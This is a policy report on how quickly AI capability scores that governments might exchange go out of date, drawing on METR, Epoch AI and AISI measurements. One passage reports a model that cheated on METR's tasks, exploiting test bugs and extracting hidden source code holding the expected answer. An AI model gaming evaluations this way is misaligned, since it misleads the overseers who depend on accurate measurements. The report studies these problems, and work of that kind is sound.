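# How long a declared AI capability score stays valid, and how often states would need to report

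## Declared capability scores and what governments exchange today

An AI capability score measures how well an AI model performed on a defined set of tasks, such as the share of programming problems it solved. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and researchers use them to compare models. A declared score is one that a government formally reports to another government as information about what its own AI can do. No government has announced that it exchanges such scores with a rival. Researchers have proposed for some years that states share tests of AI to lower the risk of conflict, and the United States and China have had an official dialogue on the risks of advanced AI since September 2026.

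Any declared score may be out of date by the time another government reads it. Since the test, the model or the software around it may have changed, or the declaring state may have built a better model.

### What goes into a score

A capability score is the result of a testing procedure, though people tend to speak of it as a property of the model. A reader needs to know six things about that procedure to interpret the score.

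The model is a particular set of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The testers choose a task set, which may contain a few dozen problems or several thousand. They add a scaffold (or harness), which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to plan, so that it can, for example, run its own code and read the error messages. They also set a computing budget, which limits how long the model may work and how many attempts it gets, and a scoring rule that defines success. The test date matters too, because it determines which versions of all these were available.

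A model's score can depend heavily on the number of tries it gets and the scoring rule. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model always solves 20, has a one-in-five chance of solving each of another 40 on any given try, and never solves the remaining 40. With one try per task, its expected score is 20 + (40 × 0.2) = 28. If it gets five tries per task and only one must succeed, its chance of solving each of the middle 40 tasks is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and its expected score rises to about 47. If all five tries must succeed, its expected score is about 20. The weights are identical in all three cases. A government could truthfully declare 20, 28 or 47, and a reader could not interpret the score without knowing the number of tries and the scoring rule.

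Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, using better prompts, better tools, more computing time and sometimes a little further training. It is needed because nobody can read a model's abilities off its weights. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, notes that it is not obvious what foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, can do once training ends. It adds that new capabilities often come to light only after further red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

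A score may therefore be low because the model is weak or because the testers did not try very hard. Limited effort in testing would be convenient for a government that wanted to look less capable than it was, since it could report a low score without falsifying any numbers.

### Why anyone would exchange them

The case for exchanging scores comes from the history of confidence-building measures. In standard United Nations usage, these are planned procedures to prevent hostilities and escalation, reduce military tension and build mutual trust between countries. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to notify one another of major military activities and exchange information about them. The practice is older, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. Such measures do not limit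 either side's arsenal, but when they work, they make each side's behaviour less surprising to the other.

Shoker and colleagues list seven measures that might do this for foundation models, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves). They favor such measures in large part because governments can act on them faster than on treaties, which take years to negotiate and are hard to amend. Governments can start a confidence-building measure small, change it as the technology changes, and drop it if it fails. They also argue that safety research and performance research are separate streams, so rivals can cooperate on safety without giving away their performance research.

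That last argument fits capability scores less well than safety tests, because scores describe performance, the thing states are most reluctant to disclose. Still, a reader who sees a score learns very little about how the developers achieved it. Shoker and colleagues make a similar point about system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses, limits and test results. The cards show outsiders what a model can do without giving the research details that would let anyone copy it. But outsiders find the results hard to check, partly because a card often describes a version of the model that the public never gets to use. The problem is worse between adversaries, since a state may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report its capabilities.

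The proposals that followed vary in how much governments would share. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, put a list of possible measures before a group of member states in May 2024. Under one of them, states would exchange methods for testing and evaluating AI by voluntarily publishing their best practices and the lessons they had learned. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, by Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes benchmarks (standard task sets with agreed scoring) that experts from several countries would build and accept together. His example is an AI system inside a nuclear early-warning network, where every nuclear power has an interest in knowing that the other side's system performs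 as expected.

Reynolds is concerned with reliability, whereas a government watching a rival's most advanced general models would worry more about what they make possible, such as attacks on its computer networks. But the incentives he describes still apply. States may not report systems that do badly, to protect their reputations, and they may stay out of the scheme altogether to avoid revealing systems that do well. A government that receives a score therefore has to consider why the other side was willing to send it.

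### How a score differs from a missile count

States have long made arms control declarations, mostly of things that can be counted. An AI capability score is a poor fit for that kind of inventory.

The number of missiles a country holds changes only when somebody builds, buys or destroys one, and the number at a given base only when somebody moves one. These acts take time and involve physical objects, so anyone who knows last year's count and roughly how many missiles the factories can make in a year can work out how wrong the count could be by now. This probably helps explain why treaty partners could accept reports at fixed and fairly long intervals. The count also doesn't depend on how hard the inspector tries, so two competent inspectors at the same base should arrive at the same number.

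A model's score can change even when everything inspectors can count stays the same. An engineer might rewrite the scaffold, or a developer might train the existing model a little further and overwrite the old file. A better prompting method published elsewhere can improve a model that nobody has altered for months. Aerial surveillance and factory inspections may detect none of this. Training a large new model is a partial exception because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Shoker and colleagues note that governments have concentrated on controlling hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. They also expect hardware controls to fall short, partly because developers can improve models through better algorithms and fine-tuning, a light form of further training.

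Missile counts also leave out quality, such as accuracy and range, so a new guidance system can make every missile in an inventory more dangerous without changing the count. Arms controllers mostly chose to have states declare quantities and left quality to intelligence agencies. A declared capability score is harder to keep valid because it measures quality, which can change without any visible sign.

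Biology may offer a closer precedent than missiles. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention report on their own activities through standard forms, and Puscas finds that submissions have been sparse and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but unwillingness has been the larger and more lasting obstacle. A state may declare that little has changed while its biotechnology industry moves ahead. It may also file wrong information by mistake, because officials ran out of time or two agencies failed to coordinate. Critics have also warned that scientific advances could make the forms outdated. All of these failures could recur with AI scores. A stale declaration is perhaps the most likely, since a state can resubmit its previous score without any effort or lying.

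### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI, during trade consultations in the United States, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit within days. The two sides agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reported by Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to notify.

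Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster Voice of America that before the channel could be used, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Declared scores would need the same groundwork. Private companies hold most of the leading models, at least in the United States, so they would have to report scores to their government before it could share them abroad.

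On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a New York speech that Washington expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said a main achievement was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but no written statement released after the talks contained it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of what they would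 contain or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

The leaders' next chance to meet is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend (Interfax, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026).

As of that date neither government has announced an agreement to declare capability scores, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described on 10 November would not amount to one. A government could learn how its rival tests models for skill at breaking into computer networks without learning how any of the rival's models scored. The incident channel is even further from score reporting, because it would carry news of things that have already gone wrong. Neither side can interpret a declared score without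 knowing the test behind it, so exchanging methods would be a sensible first step for governments that meant to exchange results later, though these two may not intend to. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA quoted, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, although he allowed that the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure.

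### What a reader could conclude

Suppose governments started exchanging scores, and one received a score from a rival that it had no reason to think dishonest. The rival's testers ran the 100 tasks of the earlier example on 10 January, under the five-try rule, and their model solved 47. The declaration arrived on 1 March. When an official uses it on 1 June to prepare a minister for a meeting, the result is 142 days old, although the government received it only 92 days earlier.

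She can conclude that on 10 January one of the rival's models could solve 47 of those tasks with that scaffold and budget, provided the answers had not leaked into its training data. If they had, the model might have been repeating memorized answers. Otherwise, the rival could do at least this much on that day.

The official's minister will ask whether the rival's AI can do something dangerous. A test score is poor evidence that it can't, so he will want an upper limit on the rival's capability. To get from the declared score of 47 to an upper limit for 1 June, the official has to allow for the higher score that more skilful testers would have got from the same model in January, any stronger model the rival had but did not declare, and everything its developers have done in the 142 days since. How far above 47 could the rival be by now, and what would it have had to promise, or report since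 January, for her to estimate the difference?

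## What it means for a score to go out of date

The official is trying to estimate the staleness of the January score. Staleness is the difference between a declared score and what the same test would show now, where changes since the test have caused the difference. A more exact version needs some notation. Write S(m, e, T) for the score that model m gets on version T of a test when the testers use elicitation e, scaffold included. In January the rival declared S(m₀, e₀, T₀) = 47. On a later date t, the staleness of that declaration is

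S(mₜ, eₜ, Tₜ) − S(m₀, e₀, T₀)

Here mₜ is the rival's current model, eₜ is the best elicitation its testers now have, and Tₜ is the current version of the test. Four kinds of change in these three variables can open a gap, because developers can either alter a model or replace it. The scores after January in the table below are invented, and each row adds one change to those in the rows above.

| Change since 10 January | Score on a fresh test | Was 47 true when declared? | What would repair the declaration |
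|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write a better scaffold for the same weights | 55 | Yes, with the January scaffold | Test the same weights with the new scaffold |
| The developer trains the model further and keeps its name | 60 | Yes, for the weights tested in January | Test the new weights and identify them in the declaration |
| A stronger model overtakes the declared one | 75 | Yes, for the older model | Declare the stronger model |
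| The test's authors correct faulty tasks | 78 | Yes as a test result, no as a measure of ability | Rescore the old answers, or run the declared model on the corrected test |

The staleness totals 31 points in any row order, but each row's share depends on the order. A stronger model may need less help from a scaffold, so if the new model came first, the scaffold might add 4 points instead of 8. Staleness can be negative, because an update can make a model worse at the tested tasks and a correction can lower a score.

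An old score is not necessarily stale. If nobody changed a model, a scaffold or the test between January and June, a January score would have zero staleness in June.

### Changes to the model and to its use

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. In November 2025 it noticed that models were increasingly running out of tokens, the units of text they read and write, before they finished. It raised the token budget tenfold and reran a selection of recent strong models, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The developers had not changed the models, and an October score still accurately described what a model did on the smaller budget, but only a new run could show what it did on the larger one. Two governments would have to decide whether to treat such a change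 as a change to the test or to the elicitation. It would be a change to the test if the agreed test fixes the budget, and to the elicitation if each state chooses its own.

Outsiders find it harder to detect a change in a model's weights when its name stays the same. Commercial services make such changes routinely. TAIRC's *Version Drift*, a newsletter article, notes that Google replaces the model behind its "latest" labels whenever a new release appears, while OpenAI offers dated snapshots that customers can keep using. It also cites a comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which behaved quite differently on tasks including mathematics and code generation. The researchers couldn't tell from the outputs whether new weights, new safety rules or some other hidden part of the service had caused the difference.

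A foreign government would have little way of knowing whether a model had changed since it was scored, so a declaration would have to identify the weights themselves. It could perhaps do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. A new hash in the next report would show that the weights had changed, but not whether the score had.

When a stronger model overtakes the declared one, the old score remains as accurate as before for that model, but it can mislead readers who take it for a frontier score. A fixed-model score describes one set of weights, while a frontier score describes the best model that any of a state's developers holds, including models they have never released.

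The research organisation METR publishes fixed-model scores as time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, on 19 December 2025 and its successor, Opus 4.6, 63 days later, on 20 February 2026. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about twelve. The Opus 4.5 figure was still as accurate for that model as it had been in December, but anyone who took it for the best that Anthropic could do would have been wrong by a factor of more than two, and retesting Opus 4.5 wouldn't have corrected the error.

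METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names three recent models it had no score for, including GPT-5.5. The frontier score is at least as high as the highest score on such a list, and may be higher.

### Changes to the test

METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes without any change to the model. The first figure came from METR's first set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. It also switched to new testing software at the same time.

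METR also ran the old tasks on the new software and got 270 minutes, so the software change lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50. Both numbers are very uncertain, since METR's 95% confidence interval for the original estimate ran from under two hours to about 21 hours.

Other models' scores changed much more, some up and some down. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A state therefore couldn't update its old scores by multiplying them all by one factor. It would need to test the models again, but METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and it left out some of the others because they were no longer publicly available. A state could avoid that obstacle by keeping the weights of every model it declares. It could then also use one of them as an anchor model, a frozen model that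 testers run in every round.

In March, METR found a mistake in its own statistics. For each model it fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the length of a task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so their horizons came out too high. METR (2026) reported in a technical note that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 had entered the list at about 14.5 hours, according to the news site AIgazine, and eleven days later METR corrected the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes. This kind of error is easy to repair, because METR could refit the curves to results it already had.

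At one point Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. For the month in between, the old scores were known to be unreliable and there were no corrected ones to replace them. Two governments could be in the same position between reports.

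GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, in the old version of FrontierMath and 72.5% in the new one, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by Digital Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services. According to the article, the ranking of models broadly held, but the two scores come from different reports with wide margins of error.

A rough calculation suggests that a fresh run or different settings probably caused some of the rise, in addition to the correction. The earlier score of 35% means the model solved 17 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch kept private. Epoch corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If the old version had wrongly failed the model on all twelve, and the model had solved none of the seven, it would now have 29 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 71%. The correction could hardly have raised the score above that.

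In an earlier and smaller repair to FrontierMath, in January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch regraded the answers it had stored. The statement of the other was wrong, so Epoch had to run that problem again on every model that had scored over 10%. To make both corrections, a state would need to have kept the models' answers and the models themselves, not only the total scores.

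A test can also lose its value because its answers leak into training data, which testers call contamination. If the leak comes after the declaration, the declared score remains sound but later scores are inflated, so the declared score looks more out of date than it is. Testers can fix this by using new, secret tasks. Checks for contamination can be inconclusive. For example, OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check found no sign of a leak, but samples this small could easily miss one.

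Saturation distorts the measure in the opposite direction. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score can't rise much further, even if its abilities do. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR marks horizons above 16 hours as unreliable and that only five of its 228 tasks are that long. Suppose the rival had solved 99 of the 100 tasks in January. The formula for staleness could then never give more than one point, however strong the rival became, and a minister might find that reassuring. Seeing how much the rival had improved would require a harder test.

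### Scores that were wrong or undefined from the start

A score may stop holding for reasons other than the passage of time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and obtained three very different horizons from one set of runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

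Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

A government that received the figure of 11.3 hours in June and heard about the figure of 270 hours in July might conclude that the score had gone out of date, although nothing had changed. Testing the model again would produce the same three figures. The governments would have to agree on a rule for handling cheating before the test, and even that might not be enough, since METR already had a rule and still wouldn't vouch for the result, which depended heavily on how much of the cheating it had detected.

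Less dramatic choices can also change a score. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left those out, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR considers either approach reasonable. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. One of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. Before a government attributes a gap between two scores to events since the test, it should ask whether two competent teams could have produced the same gap on the same day.

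When a test is corrected, it can be unclear whether an old score is stale or wrong. FrontierMath's faulty problems were faulty from the day Epoch published them, so an old score was never an accurate measure of mathematical ability, though it is still a correct result on a named version of the test. Here it counts as stale, because a declaring state would have followed the procedure both governments had accepted, and the accepted version has since changed. A state that ran the test improperly or copied down the wrong total has made an error, and should withdraw the score with effect from the original date. The distinction matters between rivals because a government that mistakes a stale score for a wrong one may accuse an honest partner of lying.

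### A better scaffold from a third party

Suppose the rival's January declaration was entirely truthful, and the rival has not changed its weights or trained a new model since. In April, a university in a third country publishes a better scaffold that would let the same weights solve 70 of the 100 tasks. Is the declaration now false, misleading or just old?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime later gave the same model a new scaffold. The model then exploited 71% of them on a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

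If the declaration is about the model, whether it goes out of date depends on its wording. "On 10 January these weights solved 47 tasks with this scaffold and budget" describes a past event, so no later discovery can make it false. "These weights can solve at least 47 tasks" also remains true, because the model has already solved that many. "These weights can solve no more than 47 tasks" was false on the day the state declared it, although nobody knew that until the new scaffold exposed the mistake in April. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no evaluation can support this last kind of claim, because testers have no principled way to know that they have drawn out everything a model can do.

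A declaration about the state's capability, by contrast, can go out of date even if the state does nothing, because what a state can do depends on the methods it has as well as on its weights. "We can solve 47 of these tasks with our AI" was a fair statement in January, before the scaffold existed, but it was false by April.

Whether the declaration also misleads depends on what each side knows. The scaffold is public, so the other government can guess that the score has risen, but it can't measure by how much without access to the model, which the rival has. If the rival runs the test again, gets 70 and doesn't update the declared 47, it knowingly leaves the other government with a wrong belief, even if the declaration is still literally true. The other government would be worse off if a company inside the rival state had built the scaffold and kept it secret, because then nothing would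 prompt it to guess that the score had risen.

If an outsider's invention makes a state's declared score out of date, it would be harsh to call that a breach. Wording the declaration as a dated test result protects the state from that charge, but it doesn't tell a rival government what the state's AI can do now. A declaration of present capability would, but only if someone keeps it up to date. The two governments would have to settle who does so, and how quickly, when they draft the agreement.

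### Models that learn while people use them

So far, evaluators have always had a definite set of weights to test, because developers freeze a model before testing and releasing it, and its weights stay fixed until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning after release. Its example is a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and over some months it gets better at exploiting them, though nobody intended that. The article doesn't count a chatbot that remembers a user's name or looks up a document, because those features don't change the weights. This report treats them as part of the scaffold.

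If a model kept learning while in use, the declaring state would be updating it continuously under the same name, with no release date. The state could copy the weights one night and test the copy, but the result would apply only to that night's version because the live model would keep changing. If the model learned separately for each large customer, there would be no single version to copy. The article points out that testing the live system also has a drawback, since the model would learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

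The article suggests one possible response, a "drift bound", which would require the deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the tested one and trigger an automatic retest if it moved beyond that distance. It says nobody has fully developed this idea. Two governments would also have to agree on how to measure the distance, and a small change in the weights might still make a large difference to a dangerous skill. In January 2026 the author thought learning of this kind was still fairly far off for the most advanced models.

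The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article and TAIRC both suggest that an evaluation has a half-life. In radioactivity, a half-life is the time in which half of a sample decays. The term is useful because a score can lose value while the number stays the same, but the comparison is inexact. Neither article defines a quantity that halves. A radioactive atom's chance of decaying does not rise with age, whereas a model that has gone a year without an update is probably due for one. Scores also tend to go out of date in jumps, as when Epoch replaced FrontierMath's faulty problems in a single day.

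TAIRC argues that time alone does not make an evaluation invalid, and that the date alone cannot determine when to retest. A frozen model in a tightly controlled setting may keep a useful score for a long time, while a consumer assistant with live search and frequent updates may need testing much more often. A government that wanted to estimate the half-life of a declared score would first have to choose an error it could tolerate, such as five points on the 100-task test. It could then estimate how long scores of that kind usually stay within the limit, which would differ between a fixed-model score and a frontier score.

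## How much a fixed model's score can rise after it is tested

Suppose the rival froze its weights in January and in June still has the same model that solved 47 tasks. Its engineers could still raise the model's score by changing the text it is given, the software it can use, the number of answers they collect from it and how long they let it work. These changes cost much less than training a new model. An official who has to allow for such gains needs to know how large they usually are and how soon after a test they appear.

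### Ways to raise the score of the same model

The easiest way to raise a fixed model's score is to change the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Without changing the model's weights, testers can add a few solved examples to the prompt or ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).

Tools let a model hand off work it does badly. With a Python interpreter it can compute a sum instead of guessing, and with a browser it can look up a fact. Researchers once had to train a model a little further before it could use a browser. Developers now train models to use tools before release, so testers usually only have to switch a tool on, without changing the weights.

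A scaffold combines many calls to the model into one long task, again without altering the weights. The simplest common design, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and takes the next action. In more elaborate scaffolds, some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. The scaffold also manages the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. When the record of a long task outgrows the window, the scaffold can delete the oldest part, or have the model summarize the record and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction.

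Testers can also collect many answers and submit one. If a model solves a task on one try in five, as in the earlier example of 100 tasks, at least one of 29 independent answers will be right more than 99% of the time. But if most of the wrong answers share a mistake, a majority vote will select it. The testers need a way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that runs the proposed code, a second model trained to grade answers, or the same model with a different prompt.

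A model given more working time can use more tokens, either to think more before each step or to take more steps and correct its errors.

Fine-tuning is the only method that changes the weights. Testers might train the model on a few thousand solved problems like those in the test, which produces a new file with a new hash. Strictly speaking, the new score belongs to a different model, but a rival government would still care about it because anyone with the declared weights can quickly make the better version. Two governments would have to decide whether a declaration covers only the tested weights or also versions a developer could cheaply train from them.

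The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists most of these techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The protocol calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. A competent and honest team could therefore miss much of what its own model can do.

### The compute-equivalent gain

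Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may be very different achievements, which makes these methods hard to compare. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute, the total computation spent on training, to get the same improvement without the method. The calculation has four steps:

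1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the method would reach p*.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, C′/C.

The definition assumes that the developers got the best performance they could from each amount of compute.

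The third step is the hard one, and Davidson and colleagues handled it in two ways. The first was to find a small model with the method that beat a large model without it. On school mathematics problems, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a trained grader that chose among 100 answers beat a 175-billion-parameter model with no grader. The large model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the grader was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute. When they had no such pair, they assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. In one experiment, 200 times more compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of training the grader raised it by 8. The better training was therefore equivalent to about 200^(8/20), or 8, times the compute.

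| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A trained grader choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
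| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model as much as increasing its training compute more than 5 times would, and some as much as an increase of more than 20 times. Each method usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, as a one-time expense. They concluded that developers should leave a safety buffer for later improvements.

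The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on results from researchers who had reasons to pick tests that favored their methods. Many gains were confined to one domain. The model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation system, yet it translated no better than before. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting was smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with a different family of models. Their logarithmic rule gave one combination of methods a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test, a figure they doubted. A huge gain may only mean that extra training compute does little for that test.

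To convert a compute-equivalent gain into points she could add to a score of 47, the official would have to know how many points each doubling of training compute adds. If each doubling added 5 points, a fivefold gain would raise the score by 5 × log₂5, or about 12 points, and a twentyfold gain would raise it by about 22. If each doubling added only 1 point, the same gains would raise it by about 2 and 4 points. The rival could work out the conversion from a family of its own models of different sizes, but the official would have to rely on what it told her.

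The survey is also dated, because its models were mostly from 2020 to 2023, when a developer might release one without any of these improvements. Several of the improvements, such as training on human instructions, are now standard before release. The score a state declares for a model that has them already includes their gains.

### Experiments with the model held constant

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments that AISI's researchers have since run on the token budget. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the same simple ReAct scaffold. The five benchmarks covered software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times more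 than such tests usually allow. The scaffold compacted the record whenever it grew too long, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was correct. The researchers also included AISI's existing results for ten models on cybersecurity tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on its two software benchmarks. AISI counted tokens as each model worked, so one set of runs also gives the score at every smaller budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the main cybersecurity set only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For the strongest models, the estimated time horizon on these cybersecurity tasks, measured at a success rate of 80% rather than 50%, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the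 budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

The effect of extra computing varied a lot between tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, while the value of feedback and of separate parallel attempts varied by benchmark. Two governments therefore could not agree on a single correction for a small budget and apply it to every declared score.

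On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. As a formula, the score at budget B is about

S(B) = S(B₀) + g × log₂(B/B₀)

where B₀ is the original budget and g is the gain per doubling. If g were 3 points on the 100-task test, ten times the budget would turn 47 into about 57. The rival could have found those 10 points in January by spending more, so they show that the score was too low for the model's ability from the start. Passing time matters when the price of computing falls. If the price halved every year and the rival kept spending the same amount per task, its frozen model would gain about 3 points a year without anyone inventing anything.

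Sampling many answers can also raise a score by a large margin. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes an independent researcher's system that collects up to 29 answers per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The system presents some puzzles as text and some as slightly distorted pictures, and for others it asks the models to write a program that produces the answer. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning side by side and choose two answers to submit, which is the number the benchmark allows.

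The system scored 72.9% on puzzles that Land had not seen, compared with 52.9% for GPT-5.2 alone at its highest reasoning setting and 37.6% for Opus 4.5 alone. It cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times GPT-5.2's $1.90. Because the system draws on three models, a state that held only one of them could not have reproduced the score, although GPT-5.2 supplied 21 of the 29 answers and did all the judging. Land also reports that fixed reasoning templates and repeated rounds of refinement made the answers more alike and lowered the score, so a state could work hard on elicitation and honestly declare less than its model could do.

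The rise was larger in mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system in which one agent coordinates others that search the literature, write code and review each other's proofs. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, it solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which most of its agents run on, had scored 19%. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers didn't see them. But several things changed at once. Epoch AI's usual software sets a hard limit on tokens, and Google's system had none. One of its agents could also call on Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system. Google's figures therefore don't separate the effects of better organisation and more computing on the 29-point rise. Both scores also date from before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June.

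METR, by contrast, found almost no gain from changing the scaffold. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the commercial coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built around their own models. To check whether differences could be due to chance, it recalculated each time horizon on many random resamples of the results. Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5%. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

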